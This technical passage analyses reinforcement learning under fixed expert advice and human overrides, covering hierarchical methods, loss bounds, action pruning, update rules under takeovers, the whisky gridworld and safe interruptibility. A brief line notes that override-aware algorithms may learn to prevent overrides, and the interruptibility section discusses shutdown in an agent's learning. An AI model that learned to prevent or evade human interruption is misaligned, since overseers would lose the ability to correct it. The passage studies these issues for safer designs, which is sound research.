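Dietterich's own method, MAXQ, also divides a task into subtasks, but defines each one by a goal that the agent learns to reach, instead of by a program. When he tried MAXQ on the same maze, it converged about ten times faster than ordinary Q-learning. But it stored 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for ordinary Q-learning and the 4,300 that Parr reported for his method. Dietterich did not report a run of HAMQ, so the experiment does not show which of the two hierarchical methods learns faster.

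Parts of Parr's program were hard to express as goals. In one manoeuvre, the agent tried to move one step back and then five steps sideways, whether or not the moves succeeded. MAXQ subtasks cannot count steps, so Dietterich replaced this with the goal of moving at least one square back and three squares sideways.

The two methods also differ in what counts as a solution. For example, an agent may have to leave a room by one of two doors to reach a goal outside. If a HAM leaves the choice of door open, HAMQ learns to use whichever door is better for the whole journey, which Dietterich calls hierarchical optimality. MAXQ can instead treat leaving the room as a separate subtask and learn the quickest way out, wherever the goal is. The agent can reuse that solution for any goal, but it may leave by the worse door for the whole journey. Dietterich calls this recursive optimality, because each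 subtask is solved as well as possible given the solutions to the subtasks below it.

Eliminating the advised states gives hierarchical optimality. The values of the free states enter U through P_CF, so an agent deciding whether to enter C takes into account where the advice will lead it.

### The best policy that the program permits

Eliminating the fixed states does not itself make the result worse, but the fixed behaviour limits how good the result can be. If the optimal policy requires an action that the program rules out, that policy cannot be found with more computation or experience.

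Dietterich demonstrated this with a simulated taxi that collects a passenger and drives to one of four destinations. After the taxi has moved one square with the passenger on board, the passenger changes the destination with probability 0.3. Under the hierarchy, a trip to a destination is a subroutine that runs until the taxi arrives, so the taxi responds slowly to the change. MAXQ reached the best policy possible under this hierarchy after about 40,000 steps. Ordinary Q-learning took roughly twice as long to reach the same level, but then kept improving until its performance was optimal.

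One remedy is to write a better program, and researchers have tried to automate this. Panov and Skrynnik used a learning algorithm to build the machines for a task in which a robot arm stacks cubes. In preliminary experiments, this method learned faster than standard Q-learning. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) develops control programs for a computer game with the help of a language model. It cites hierarchies of machines as an earlier formalism for partial control programs.

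Another remedy is to let the agent reconsider during a subroutine. Dietterich gradually shortened how long the taxi had to follow a subroutine, until it could choose again after every step. Its performance dropped temporarily, because it was reaching situations it had seldom met in training, but then became optimal. An agent under a fixed advice policy cannot do this, since it must follow the advice until it leaves C.

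## How much value the advice costs, and when it adds value

Fixing the expert's advice in some states removes choices from the agent and adds none. If the states and rewards stay the same, this can lower the highest value the agent can achieve but cannot raise it.

### The order of the values

Every composite policy is also a policy, so V_C(s) cannot exceed V*(s). If π_c also gives probabilities for the free states, the agent can copy it there, which means that following π_c everywhere is one of the composite policies. With V_πc for the value of doing so, the order in every state is

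V_πc(s) ≤ V_C(s) ≤ V*(s)

Suppose the expert adds states to C without changing the advice in the old ones. Every composite policy for the larger set is also a composite policy for the smaller one. The maximum is therefore taken over a subset of the earlier policies, so V_C falls or stays the same in every state.

In the two-state example, let π_c take a2 in both states. Starting from s1, the agent can earn 10 if C is empty, 1 if C contains only s2, and −10 if C contains both.

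The loss in value from advising several states together can be more or less than the sum of the losses from advising each one alone. Advising a2 in s1 alone loses nothing, because a2 is the best action there, and advising a2 in s2 alone lowers the value by 9. Advising both lowers it by 20, because the agent can no longer avoid s2. Advising a1 in s1 lowers the value by 9, and adding the advice to take a2 in s2 causes no further loss for an agent that starts in s1, because it never reaches s2.

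Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, found a similar effect in decision support, where a program offers a doctor several treatments to choose from. They measure the value that remains if the user always picks the worst option offered. In one of their examples, two sets of suggestions each stay within the permitted loss of 5%, but together they exceed it.

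### An upper bound on the loss

The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, expresses the difference between the values of any two policies μ and ν in terms of advantages:

V_μ(s) − V_ν(s) = E_μ [ Σ_t γ^t A_ν(s_t,a_t) ]

E_μ is the average over trajectories that start in s and follow μ. The proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) starts from the fact that the advantage at step t is, on average, r_t + γV_ν(s_{t+1}) − V_ν(s_t). Multiplying this by γ^t and summing over the steps cancels the value of every later state, which appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the discounted rewards under μ minus V_ν(s).

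To apply the lemma, let ν be an optimal policy, and let μ follow the advice in C and copy ν in F. The actions of μ in the free states then have an advantage of 0. In an advised state c, the average advantage is minus the shortfall of the advice,

δ(c) = V*(c) − Σ_a π_c(a|c) Q*(c,a)

where Q* is the action value under the optimal policy. The shortfall is the cost of following the advice once and acting optimally afterwards. Let N_μ(s,c) be the expected discounted number of visits to c under μ, starting from s. V_C is at least as high as V_μ, because μ is a composite policy, and therefore

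V*(s) − V_C(s) ≤ Σ_c N_μ(s,c) δ(c)

where the sum runs over the advised states.

With the bad advice in s2, the shortfall there is 10 − (−10) = 20. The policy μ takes a2 in s1 and visits s2 once, so the bound from s1 is 20. The true loss is 10 − 1 = 9, because the best composite policy avoids s2. The right-hand side of the bound is the loss of an agent that plans with V* and encounters the advice only afterwards. If the advice is right with probability p, the bound is 20(1 − p). This equals the true loss when p is at least 0.55, because going to s2 is then the best choice.

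By the lemma, the best composite policy's entire loss of 9 arises in s1, where it takes a1, which has an advantage of −9. The policy never reaches s2. Because s1 is a free state, a record of overrides would be empty, even though the advice causes the loss.

The loss can also be bounded without visit counts. The expected discounted visits to all states sum to at most 1/(1−γ), so the loss is at most the largest shortfall divided by 1−γ. Zhou and Mannor (2025), in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space*, prove this bound for any restriction of the available actions. In the one-state machine described earlier, where the advice is to idle, each idle step loses 1, so the bound at γ = 0.9 is 10, which equals the true loss. The bound can be far too high when advised states are rarely visited. If an advised state has a shortfall of 50 and an expected 0.01 discounted visits, the advice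 there lowers the value by at most 0.5, but the simpler bound at γ = 0.9 is 500.

These bounds require Q*, which means solving the problem without advice. Using the lemma in the other direction avoids this. Let μ be the optimal policy and ν the best composite policy. No action in a free state has a positive advantage over ν, so any gain from dropping the advice must come from the advised states. The loss is therefore at most

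(1/(1−γ)) · max_c [ max_a Q_C(c,a) − V_C(c) ]

The bracket contains the largest gain from deviating once from the advice in c. If this gain is 0 in every advised state, the advice doesn't reduce the value of any starting state.

### Gains from learning and from the expert's knowledge

If the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, can solve the problem exactly, and has the right reward, fixing its behaviour cannot increase value and may reduce it. Fixing behaviour can add value only when one of these conditions fails. The agent may still be learning, the expert may know something the agent does not, or the agent's reward may be wrong.

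In Parr and Russell's maze, the agent learned much faster with their program, but the program did not raise the highest attainable value.

An expert's advice can add value when the expert knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose a coin toss before each episode decides whether the two payoffs in s2 are swapped, and only the expert sees the result. Both actions in s2 then earn 0 on average, so an agent without advice takes the sure reward of 1 in s1. If the expert always dictates the action that earns 10, s2 is worth 10 and the agent should go there, so the advice adds 9.

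This is consistent with the ordering because the expert's rule depends on the coin, which the agent's state does not include. An agent that saw the coin would earn 10 without advice. If the expert could not see the coin either, the advice would add nothing. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for advice from language models, which is informative only if it correlates with action values the agent does not know.

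Doctors often have such knowledge, for example of a patient's preferences about side effects. Milani Fard and Pineau therefore let the program narrow the options and the person choose among them, reversing the roles of expert and agent. In their experiment on a web navigation task, people with hints from the program did better than either people or the program alone. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for learning such sets of nearly equivalent treatments without a model of the transitions.

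### When the agent's reward is wrong

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) calls a reward function misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it fails to meet the user's expectations. Suppose that in s2 of the two-state example, a1 actually earns −10 and a2 earns 10, but the agent's reward function still has the original numbers, which are the other way round. Its rewards in s1 are correct. The table shows what happens from s1 as the expert fixes the truly best action in more states.

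| Fixed behaviour | Action in s1 | Value by the agent's reward | True earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | a2 | 10 | −10 |
| a2 in s2 | a1 | 1 | 1 |
| a2 in s1 and s2 | a2 | −10 | 10 |

The value by the agent's reward falls as C grows, as the ordering requires, but the true earnings rise.

Correct advice in s2 improves the true result by 11, but the agent still earns only 1 of the possible 10. It expects to lose 10 by following the advice in s2, so it takes the sure reward in s1 instead of going there. For this agent to earn 10, the expert must also dictate a2 in s1 or correct the agent's reward. An agent that ignored the advice when planning would happen to earn 10 here, because it would go to s2 expecting to take a1, and the advice would make it take a2.

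The expert may only suspect that the reward is wrong. If the payoffs are swapped with probability q, the unadvised agent earns 10 − 20q on average. If the expert fixes a2 in s2, the agent avoids s2 and earns 1 whether or not the payoffs are swapped, so fixing a2 is better on average when q is above 0.45. Blocking the way to s2 would have the same effect.

Advice can correct a wrong reward only if the expert does not make the same mistake in the advice. In an example from Mechergui and Sreedharan, an agent can press two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who confuses the switches writes a reward that sends the agent to the unsafe state. The same supervisor would advise the agent to press the wrong switch.

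Mechergui and Sreedharan also point out that people may leave states out of a reward function because they believe the agent cannot reach them. For example, they may not expect a robot to jump onto a table. Someone who later sees the robot on the table may well know what it should do next, and advice for that state can then make up for the omission.

### Removing bad actions instead of dictating good ones

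An expert who can estimate how good each action is doesn't have to dictate one. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the expert prunes (removes) actions, and the agent chooses among the rest. Let Q_H(s,a) be the expert's estimate of Q*(s,a), and suppose no estimate is wrong by more than β. The expert prunes an action if its estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in the same state.

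The best action is never pruned. Its estimate is at most β too low and any other action's estimate is at most β too high, so its estimate is at most 2β below the highest one. An action that is kept can be worse than the best one by at most 4β, which is the permitted gap of 2β plus an error of up to β in each of the two estimates. In the two-state example, the true gaps between the actions are 9 in s1 and 20 in s2, so an expert whose estimates are accurate to within 2 would prune every action except the best one in both states.

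The highest attainable value after pruning is still V*. If the same expert instead dictated the action with the highest estimate, that action could be up to 2β worse than the best one, and the agent could never correct the error. With pruning, a single mistake can lose up to 4β in value, but the agent can learn to avoid it.

Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that the value of the agent's whole policy is never more than 4β below V*, but their proof establishes this limit only for a single action. In the one-state machine, running once and then acting optimally is worth 10, and idling once is worth 9. With β = 0.25, the expert may estimate these values as 9.75 and 9.25, so the advice still allows idling. An agent that always idles earns 0, which is 10 below V* and exceeds the stated limit of 4β = 1. The performance difference lemma gives the correct limit for a whole policy, 4β/(1−γ),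 which is 10 here.

Milani Fard and Pineau's rule does cover repeated mistakes. It keeps an action only if the immediate reward, plus 1−ε times the discounted optimal value of the next state, is at least (1−ε)V*(s). Even a user who picks the worst permitted action at every step keeps a fraction 1−ε of the optimal value. The rule excludes idling for every ε below 1, because idling earns nothing now and delays all later rewards. However, it requires the exact V*, while the rule of Abel and colleagues works with estimates.

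Abel and colleagues tested pruning in two simple environments, with a program in place of a human expert. When the agent selected a pruned action, the program blocked it, left the agent in the same state and returned a low reward. This works with any learning algorithm because the agent still receives only states and rewards.

One environment was a simplified version of the video game Pong with a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. After 400,000 actions, an agent without pruning had learned to stay under the speed limit and performed almost as well as the agent with pruning, but its total return over all of training was about five times worse. Pruning mainly prevented losses during learning and made little difference to the final policy. In a taxi task, the program blocked attempts to drop the passenger anywhere except at the destination. This raised the total reward of both learning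 algorithms that Abel and colleagues tried, and one of them practically solved the task within a few episodes.

### Choosing among many restrictions

Experts often have several plausible rules and do not know which one is right. *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Theocharous and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm, CSRL, that tries many of them. Each rule lists the permitted actions in every state, so deterministic advice is a special case.

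CSRL creates one learner for each restriction and usually adds an unrestricted one. Each episode has three steps:

- CSRL selects the learner with the highest sum of its average return so far and a bonus, which is larger for learners with few episodes.
- The selected learner acts for the whole episode, and the other learners can also use the data.
- CSRL may eliminate the selected learner if its estimates have stopped changing and another learner has a higher average return.

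CSRL eliminates a learner only if a less restricted one remains. The remaining learner permits every action that the eliminated one did, so a mistaken elimination never makes a policy unavailable.

Mu and colleagues prove that, if the learners converge, CSRL in the long run selects at least one learner that permits the best policy more often than it selects any learner that excludes that policy. The best policy here is the best of those the learners converge to. If every restriction is wrong and the set contains no unrestricted learner, CSRL cannot reach V*.

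The experiments used four simulators. In the education simulator, for example, the task was to choose practice problems for artificial students modelled on the records of 3,274 real ones. Each of its 13 restrictions was a different chart of which problems a student must master before others. The table gives the number of episodes needed to reach 90% of the highest return observed.

| Task | Best restriction, known in advance | CSRL | Selection without elimination | No restriction |
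|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 360 | 790 | 2,410 | about 16,000 |
| Film recommendations | 0 | 1,408 | 1,402 | 2,160 |
| HIV treatment | 0 | 288 | 7,875 | 1,600 |
| Lunar landing | 201 | 580 | 3,011 | 1,600 |

CSRL was faster than unrestricted learning in all four tasks. Selection without elimination, an earlier method, was slower than unrestricted learning in two of them because it kept returning to poor restrictions. The zeros mean that the best restriction reached the 90% level without any learning, so some restrictions already contained much of what the agent would otherwise have had to learn. Mu and colleagues built the restrictions from optimal policies for other simulated patient groups in the HIV task and from the policies of artificial pilots in the landing task, so restrictions based on real experts' advice may help less.

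The tightest restriction in the education task also led to fast learning, but its return levelled off far below the optimum. Offering more restrictions reduces the risk that all of them are bad, but trying them takes more time. In one test, a set of five that included the best restriction did better than the full set of 13, and a set of five without it did worse.

Zhou and Mannor's later analysis separates the temporary gain from the permanent cost in problems with a single state. With n permitted actions and N rounds, the total expected loss is at most

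k √(n N log N) + Nρ

where k is a constant and ρ is the average shortfall of the best permitted action. Cutting 100 actions to 4 makes the first term, the cost of learning, five times smaller. But the second term grows in proportion to N, and so eventually exceeds any saving in the first unless ρ is 0. A restriction that excludes the best action may therefore be worthwhile in a short task and harmful in a long one.

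More training does not recover this lost value while the restriction stays in place. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies a training method that assigns zero probability to actions the initial policy never takes. The method converges to the highest value attainable with the initial policy's actions, which may be below V*.

If the agent may drop the expert's guidance, it has to recognise when its own policy has become better. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) simulates this as a repeated choice between an expert, whose average reward stays at 0.5, and a learner. The learner starts at 0 and improves by 0.01 each time it acts, up to a final level above the expert's in some runs and below it in others. Even a learner that will end at 0.95 needs 50 turns to catch up.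 A simple rule, which mostly picks whichever has earned more so far, stayed with the expert, while methods that explore more deliberately found the better option.

*ReF-HIL* (2026) also observes that human guidance can help early in learning and hold the agent back later. Its method learns a range of actions around those that people demonstrated or used when they intervened. The agent can improve on the human's actions within this range without being penalized for deviating from them, but the best action may lie outside the range.

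## What learning algorithms compute when the executed action is not their own

An agent that knows the rewards and transition probabilities can solve the advised Bellman equation directly. A learning agent has only a record of past steps, in which the expert chose the actions in the advised states. Whether its estimates approach V_C, V* or something else depends on how the learning algorithm uses those actions.

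### The next action in each update

Sarsa, like Q-learning, keeps a table of estimated action values. After the agent executes a in s, receives r and arrives in s′, both algorithms move the entry for (s,a) towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ max_b Q(s′,b)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the next executed action

Sarsa is named after the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in each update. It is on-policy, so it estimates the value of the behaviour that produces its data. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can estimate the value of one policy from data that another policy produced.

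A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π_θ directly. In the basic form that Plisnier and colleagues use, it minimises

−Σ_t R_t log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

where R_t is the discounted sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the episode. This raises the probability of actions that high returns have followed.

In an advised state s′, Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate, even if the advice policy never selects it. Sarsa uses the action the advice policy selected. Policy gradient needs no estimate for the next action, because R_t already includes the rewards that followed from the advised actions.

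Suppose the advice in the two-state example is to take a2 in s2. Sarsa's target for a2 in s1 is 0 + Q(s2,a2), which approaches −10, and a policy-gradient algorithm receives a return of −10 for the same choice. Both therefore learn to choose a1 in s1, which has a return of 1. Q-learning's target is instead the larger of the two estimates in s2.

### The corrected target

To learn V_C with Q-learning, replace the maximum with an average wherever the advice applies:

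- if s′ is a free state, the target is r + γ max_b Q(s′,b);
- if s′ is an advised state, the target is r + γ Σ_b π_c(b|s′) Q(s′,b).

If the episode ends, the target is r. On average, these targets equal the right-hand side of the advised Bellman equation, so with suitably decreasing learning rates the estimates converge to Q_C. The agent must keep trying every action in the free states. In the advised states it needs data only on the actions that π_c takes, because the estimates for other actions there have weight 0 in the average.

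The correction requires the agent to know C and π_c. If it knows only that an override has occurred, it can use the estimate for the executed action in place of the average, as Sarsa does. This target has the same expected value but varies more. For example, if the advice in s2 is right with probability 0.75 and the estimates in s2 are accurate, the single-action target for entering s2 is sometimes 10 and sometimes −10, while the average is always 5.

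A third method leaves Q-learning unchanged but records the intended action instead of the executed one. The agent then learns to solve the equivalent ordinary problem described earlier, whose solution is also V_C.

### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt analysed what happens without such corrections. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds to the ordinary model the probability P_A(a|π,s) that action a is executed in state s under policy π. They call the policy of intended actions the virtual policy and the policy of executed actions the empirical policy.

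In an ordinary MDP, a developer can state the goal of learning in several ways that all lead to an optimal policy. The paper shows that they no longer agree once something alters the actions:

- Reward maximisation looks for the policy with the highest reward actually received. Evolution strategies and other black-box searches do this by trying out whole policies and comparing their totals.
- Bellman optimality asks for a solution of the Bellman optimality equation, as Q-learning does.
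- Policy evaluation estimates the values of the current policy and then shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. The next action in the estimate can come from the intended policy or from the executed one, so there are two versions of Sarsa.

Reward maximisation accounts for every effect of the override. Bellman optimality and the intended-action version of Sarsa do not account for the override and give the optimal policy of the unaltered environment. The executed-action version of Sarsa accounts correctly for later overrides but not for an override of the current choice, because it compares actions as if the environment would execute each of them. This omission does no harm when the advice is fixed, because the agent's intended action has no effect in an advised state and is not overridden in a free state.

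The convergence theorems apply to tabular learning. If every action is executed infinitely often in every state and the learning rates decrease suitably, Q-learning's estimates converge to Q*, the action values of the unrestricted problem. Sarsa on intended actions also converges to Q*, provided its exploration fades out. Sarsa on executed actions converges to a solution of its own equations if one exists. For a fixed advice policy, that solution is Q_C, the advised value function. A successful black-box search finds the best composite policy without estimating any values.

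### Equations with no solution, and with two

An example from Langlois and Everitt shows why the executed-action equations may have no solution when the override depends on the agent's policy. The environment has one state and three actions, and γ = 0.9. Action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns to the same state. The override replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy selects action 3 with certainty.

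Suppose the agent always takes action 1. Taking action 3 once is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which is more than 2, so the agent should switch to action 3. But if it always selects action 3, the override makes the next action worth −2, and executing action 3 once is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the agent should switch back to action 1. If it mixes the two, giving action 1 any positive probability, action 3 is worth at least 2.8 and the agent should select it with certainty. No policy is therefore best according to its own action values, so Sarsa on executed actions has no policy to converge to.

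According to the paper's general theorem, any solution is also unique. This holds for fixed advice but not for every override that depends on the agent's policy. In the two-state example, suppose a supervisor forces a1 in s2 if the agent's policy prefers a2 in s1, and forces a2 in s2 otherwise. Then s2 is worth 10 to an agent that prefers a2 in s1 and −10 to one that prefers a1, and neither has a reason to change. Both policies satisfy the equations, so what the agent learns may depend on where it starts. The proof does not cover this case because it uses the same next-action probabilities for the current estimates and for the solution, although the override can differ between them.

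### Does Q-learning ignore forced bad advice?

Plisnier and colleagues use the two-state example to argue that Q-learning is not robust to bad advice. They calculate that the estimate for entering s2 converges to 10 even though the expert forces a2 there, so the agent enters s2 in every episode and receives −10. The convergence theorem for Q-learning would give this result, but it doesn't apply here because it requires the environment to execute every action in every state, and under this advice the environment never executes a1 in s2.

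Q-learning updates only the entries for executed actions, so the estimate for a1 in s2 keeps its initial value. The estimate for a2 in s2 approaches −10, and the estimate for entering s2 approaches the larger of −10 and that initial value.

| Starting estimate for a1 in s2 | Learned estimate for entering s2 | Choice in s1 | Earned per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −10 | a1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | a1 | 1 |
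| 5 | 5 | a2 | −10 |
| 10 | 10 | a2 | −10 |

The agent enters s2 if the starting value is above 1. The 10 in the original argument appears only if the programmer chooses it as the starting value. If the tables start at 0, which is common, Q-learning avoids s2, as Sarsa does.

It does so only by luck, because its estimate for s2 is 0 when it would actually receive −10. If a1 in s1 earned −1 instead of 1, the same agent would enter s2 and lose 10 in every episode, while Sarsa would choose a1 and lose 1. Lower starting values are safer here, because any value of −10 or less makes the estimate for entering s2 correct. But using them throughout the table also discourages the agent from trying new actions in the free states.

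The claim holds if the environment sometimes executes a1 in s2. Suppose the override fails in 1% of visits and the agent then takes a1. The estimate for a1 rises to 10 from any starting value, and the agent enters s2, where its average return is −9.8. The claim also holds if the agent learned to take a1 in s2 before anyone introduced the override. Its estimate for a1 is then already 10, and nothing afterwards can lower it.

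A neural network has no separate entry for a1 in s2, where the environment never executes that action. Its estimate for a1 there depends on what it has learned about other states and actions, so the error is harder to predict than in a table. The corrected target never uses this estimate, so it avoids the problem with both tables and neural networks.

### The whisky gridworld

In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, every action does get executed, so the theorems apply. The environment comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test problems. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, with a bottle of whisky in its path. Moving over the bottle earns a small reward, but afterwards many of the agent's actions are random, which makes the goal harder to reach.

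The experiment used a 4 by 2 grid, reduced from 6 by 3 to make learning easier. Once the agent had drunk the whisky, the environment replaced its action with a random one 90% of the time. The random action was left or down with probability 40% each and up or right with probability 10% each, so it tended to lead away from the goal. The discount factor was 0.99, and an episode ended after at most 100 steps.

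| Algorithm | Next action in the update | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | highest estimate | yes |
| Sarsa on intended actions | drawn from the agent's own policy | yes |
| Sarsa on executed actions | executed in the environment | no |
| Evolution strategy | none, compares total rewards | no |

The first two algorithms valued the states after the whisky as if the agent still had full control of its actions, so they counted the small reward as pure gain. Each algorithm's final policies all behaved alike. The main text reports 100 million training steps, but the appendix reports 10 million, and the number of runs is given as both 15 and 10.

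Such differences depend on whether the next action in the update comes from the executed behaviour. *AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed them to the distinction between off-policy and on-policy learning. That explanation is wrong, because both versions of Sarsa are on-policy and only one avoids the whisky.

The designer can also change what the algorithm learns by changing which action is recorded. According to Langlois and Everitt, Q-learning would avoid the whisky if it recorded the intended action, because the random steps would then count as part of the environment. This requires the executed action to depend only on the agent's action probabilities in the current state, so an override that depends on the policy in other states cannot be treated this way.

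Algorithms that take overrides into account may also learn to prevent them, if some action makes that possible.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that learns V* despite the overrides. They treat a human interruption as external to the task, so the agent should behave as if no one would ever interrupt it again. In their warehouse example, the robot should keep preferring the boxes outside, even though a person shuts it down whenever it rains.

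The formal definition compares two agents that continue from the same interrupted history. One follows the learned policy without further interruptions, and the other acts optimally. The learner is safely interruptible if the difference between the two agents' expected rewards goes to zero over time, whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever the agent does during them. A trigger need not always lead to an interruption, but the probability that it does must approach 1 over time.

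The best composite policy generally fails this test. In the paper's counterexample, γ is 0.5. In the first state, the agent can either earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move on. In the second state, it earns another 1 if it is free to choose and 0 if it is interrupted. Moving on is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if interruptions happen at least half the time. Staying is worth 1.8 in both cases. An agent that accounts for the interruptions therefore stays, and it keeps staying after they stop, even though moving on would then be worth 0.2 more.

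Sarsa learns to stay in this environment, so it is not safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong derive an equation for its long-run estimates that takes an average under the interruption policy where an interruption occurs and a maximum elsewhere. If interruptions always occur in C and never elsewhere, the corrected target solves the same equation. The paper treats the resulting estimates as biased, but they are what an agent under permanent advice ought to learn.

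Q-learning is safely interruptible if it explores sufficiently. Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible if its update takes the next action from the agent's own policy, regardless of which action the environment executes. The paper calls this variant Safe Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt use the same idea in their intended-action version and extend the result to overrides that depend on the policy. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up for several learners, also requires exploration for its Q-learning result.

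Because of this condition, the probability of an interruption may approach 1 but may not equal 1 from the start. One schedule in the paper interrupts with probability 1 − c′/√n on the nth visit to a state and explores with probability c/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With both constants at 1 and a starting estimate of 0, the environment would execute a1 in s2 on roughly 190 of the first 10,000 visits. That is enough for Q-learning to learn that a1 earns 10, even though the expert overrides the agent 99% of the time by the 10,000th visit. Without these executions of a1, the estimate would keep its starting value, but they could be unacceptable in a state where the override prevents an accident.

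*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which deleting the interrupted episodes and learning from the rest misleads the agent. One action leads by chance to a good state or a bad one, and the operator always interrupts in the bad one. After the deletions, only the action's good outcomes remain in the record, so it looks better than it is. The agent then chooses it more often, and the operator interrupts more often.

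An agent should learn V* only if the overrides will stop after training. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which uses causal diagrams to analyze the same kind of decision problem, notes that ignoring how the overrides work is in general suboptimal while they continue.

### Which action to store after a takeover

Many robots learn from a replay buffer, a stored record of past steps. When a person takes over, the recorded action could be either the one the robot intended or the one the person executed.

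Suppose a person forces the good action, a1, in s2 while the robot intends a2, and the reward is 10. If the recorded action is a1, Q-learning correctly learns that a1 earns 10. If it is a2, Q-learning learns that a2 earns 10, and when the person leaves, the robot takes a2 and receives −10. A record of executed actions always describes the environment correctly, but values learned from intended actions include the person's effect and are correct only while the person stays.

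| Stored action | Next action in the update | What the estimates approach |
|---|---|---|
| executed | highest estimate (Q-learning) | V*, if every action gets executed often enough |
| executed | average under the advice (corrected target) | V_C |
| executed | next executed action (Sarsa) | V_C |
| intended | highest estimate (Q-learning) | V_C |

On-policy methods also require knowing who chose the action. The policy-gradient formula assumes that a_t was sampled from π_θ. If π_θ gives an action probability 0.01 in some state, the formula weights that action correctly only if it is taken in about 1% of visits to that state.

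An override changes how often each action occurs. Suppose the robot's policy gives a2 in s2 a probability of 0.01, but an expert forces it on every visit, and the return is −10 each time. In a typical policy with one adjustable preference per action, each occurrence of a2 changes its preference in proportion to −10 × 0.99 = −9.9. Without the override, a2 would occur on one visit in a hundred, so the average change per visit would be about −0.1. The override makes the average change 100 times too large, and the change does not shrink as the probability falls. The preference decreases without limit, and in a neural network that uses the same parameters for all states, this can disturb behaviour elsewhere.

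When the return is positive, the error has the opposite effect. If the expert forces an action that earns 1 in a state where another would earn 10, the formula keeps raising the probability of the forced action because the data contain no other action for that state.

Plisnier and colleagues report that even proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more robust policy-gradient algorithm, diverged in their tests under the slightest overriding, though they give no figures. In an experiment by Langlois and Everitt, the environment mostly executed actions that the agent gave low probability. The basic policy-gradient algorithm ended with an average reward of −0.54, slightly below the −0.46 of Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa, which ignored the reversal. An evolution strategy reached 0.55.

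When the advice is fixed, the probability of an advised action under the composite policy does not depend on θ, so steps in C contribute nothing to the gradient. The simple remedy is therefore to sum only over steps in free states, while still including all rewards in the returns. In the two-state example, the algorithm then compares returns of 1 and −10 in s1 and learns to take a1. The method of Plisnier and colleagues, which multiplies the policy by the advice inside the network, has the same effect when the advice is deterministic.

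Storing the intended action also works if the override is permanent. Every intended action in s2 then has the same return, so the contributions cancel on average.

### Takeovers in robot learning

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a widely used system for training robot arms with human help. The system stores the executed action. An operator watches the robot and takes over with a hand-held controller when it gets stuck or makes a mistake. The operator's steps go into two buffers, one for demonstrations and one for all experience, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch draws equally from both buffers, so human steps make up a larger share of the training batches than of all experience.

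The value update takes the next action from the robot's current policy, even if a person acted at that point. The target is therefore the same type as Safe Sarsa's, and this type suits a robot that will work alone after training. When inserting a memory module into a circuit board, the robot succeeded in all 100 test trials after 1.5 hours of training. Imitation learning with the same number of episodes and interventions had a 29% success rate, and the same reinforcement-learning method with 200 demonstrations but no interventions had a 48% success rate.

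Luo and colleagues also warn that frequent long takeovers that end in success lead to overestimated values, especially early in training. The two-state example suggests one reason. If a person always takes over in some state, the robot's own action there is never executed, so the network has to estimate its value from nearby data, which consist of human actions that led to success. The estimate may be far too high, as when a1 in s2 starts at 5 or 10, and the update then carries the error back to the values of the mistakes that made the takeover necessary.

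Several systems try to prevent this. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating all steps of a rescued episode alike, and reassigns credit in the segments it identifies as poor. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) labels only the steps after the last takeover with the episode's success or failure, because only those steps show what the robot can achieve by itself.

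*ReF-HIL* keeps all executed steps and marks each one as human or autonomous. Its training method makes three changes to the value estimates:

- For up to 10 autonomous steps before each takeover, it lowers the estimated value of the robot's action relative to a reference action learned from successful human behaviour.
- In the update, it compares the robot's own next action with the reference action and uses the higher estimate.
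- If a person marks a state as beyond recovery, it sets the value there to the cost of continuing without success.

The developers tested the system with a real robot arm on five tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap, fitting a gear and inserting a plug. Training started from 20 human demonstrations per task. The robot reached 90% success without help after 18 to 63 minutes of active training and finished with success rates of 91.7% to 100%. On average, the system learned more efficiently and succeeded more often than the other methods compared, including HIL-SERL. These figures are for the whole system, so they do not isolate the effect of marking human steps.

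The point at which a takeover is recorded as starting can affect performance. In *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid robot learned to erase a whiteboard from data with human interventions. A penalty marked the boundary between the robot's failure and the person's recovery. By default, the penalty came after the first moments of the takeover, when the operator was still adapting to the robot's position, and the success rate was 80%. In a version that estimated values over a longer horizon, the success rate was 65%. Moving the penalty to the very start of the takeover mixed the operator's adjustments with the recovery and reduced the success rate further, to 50%.

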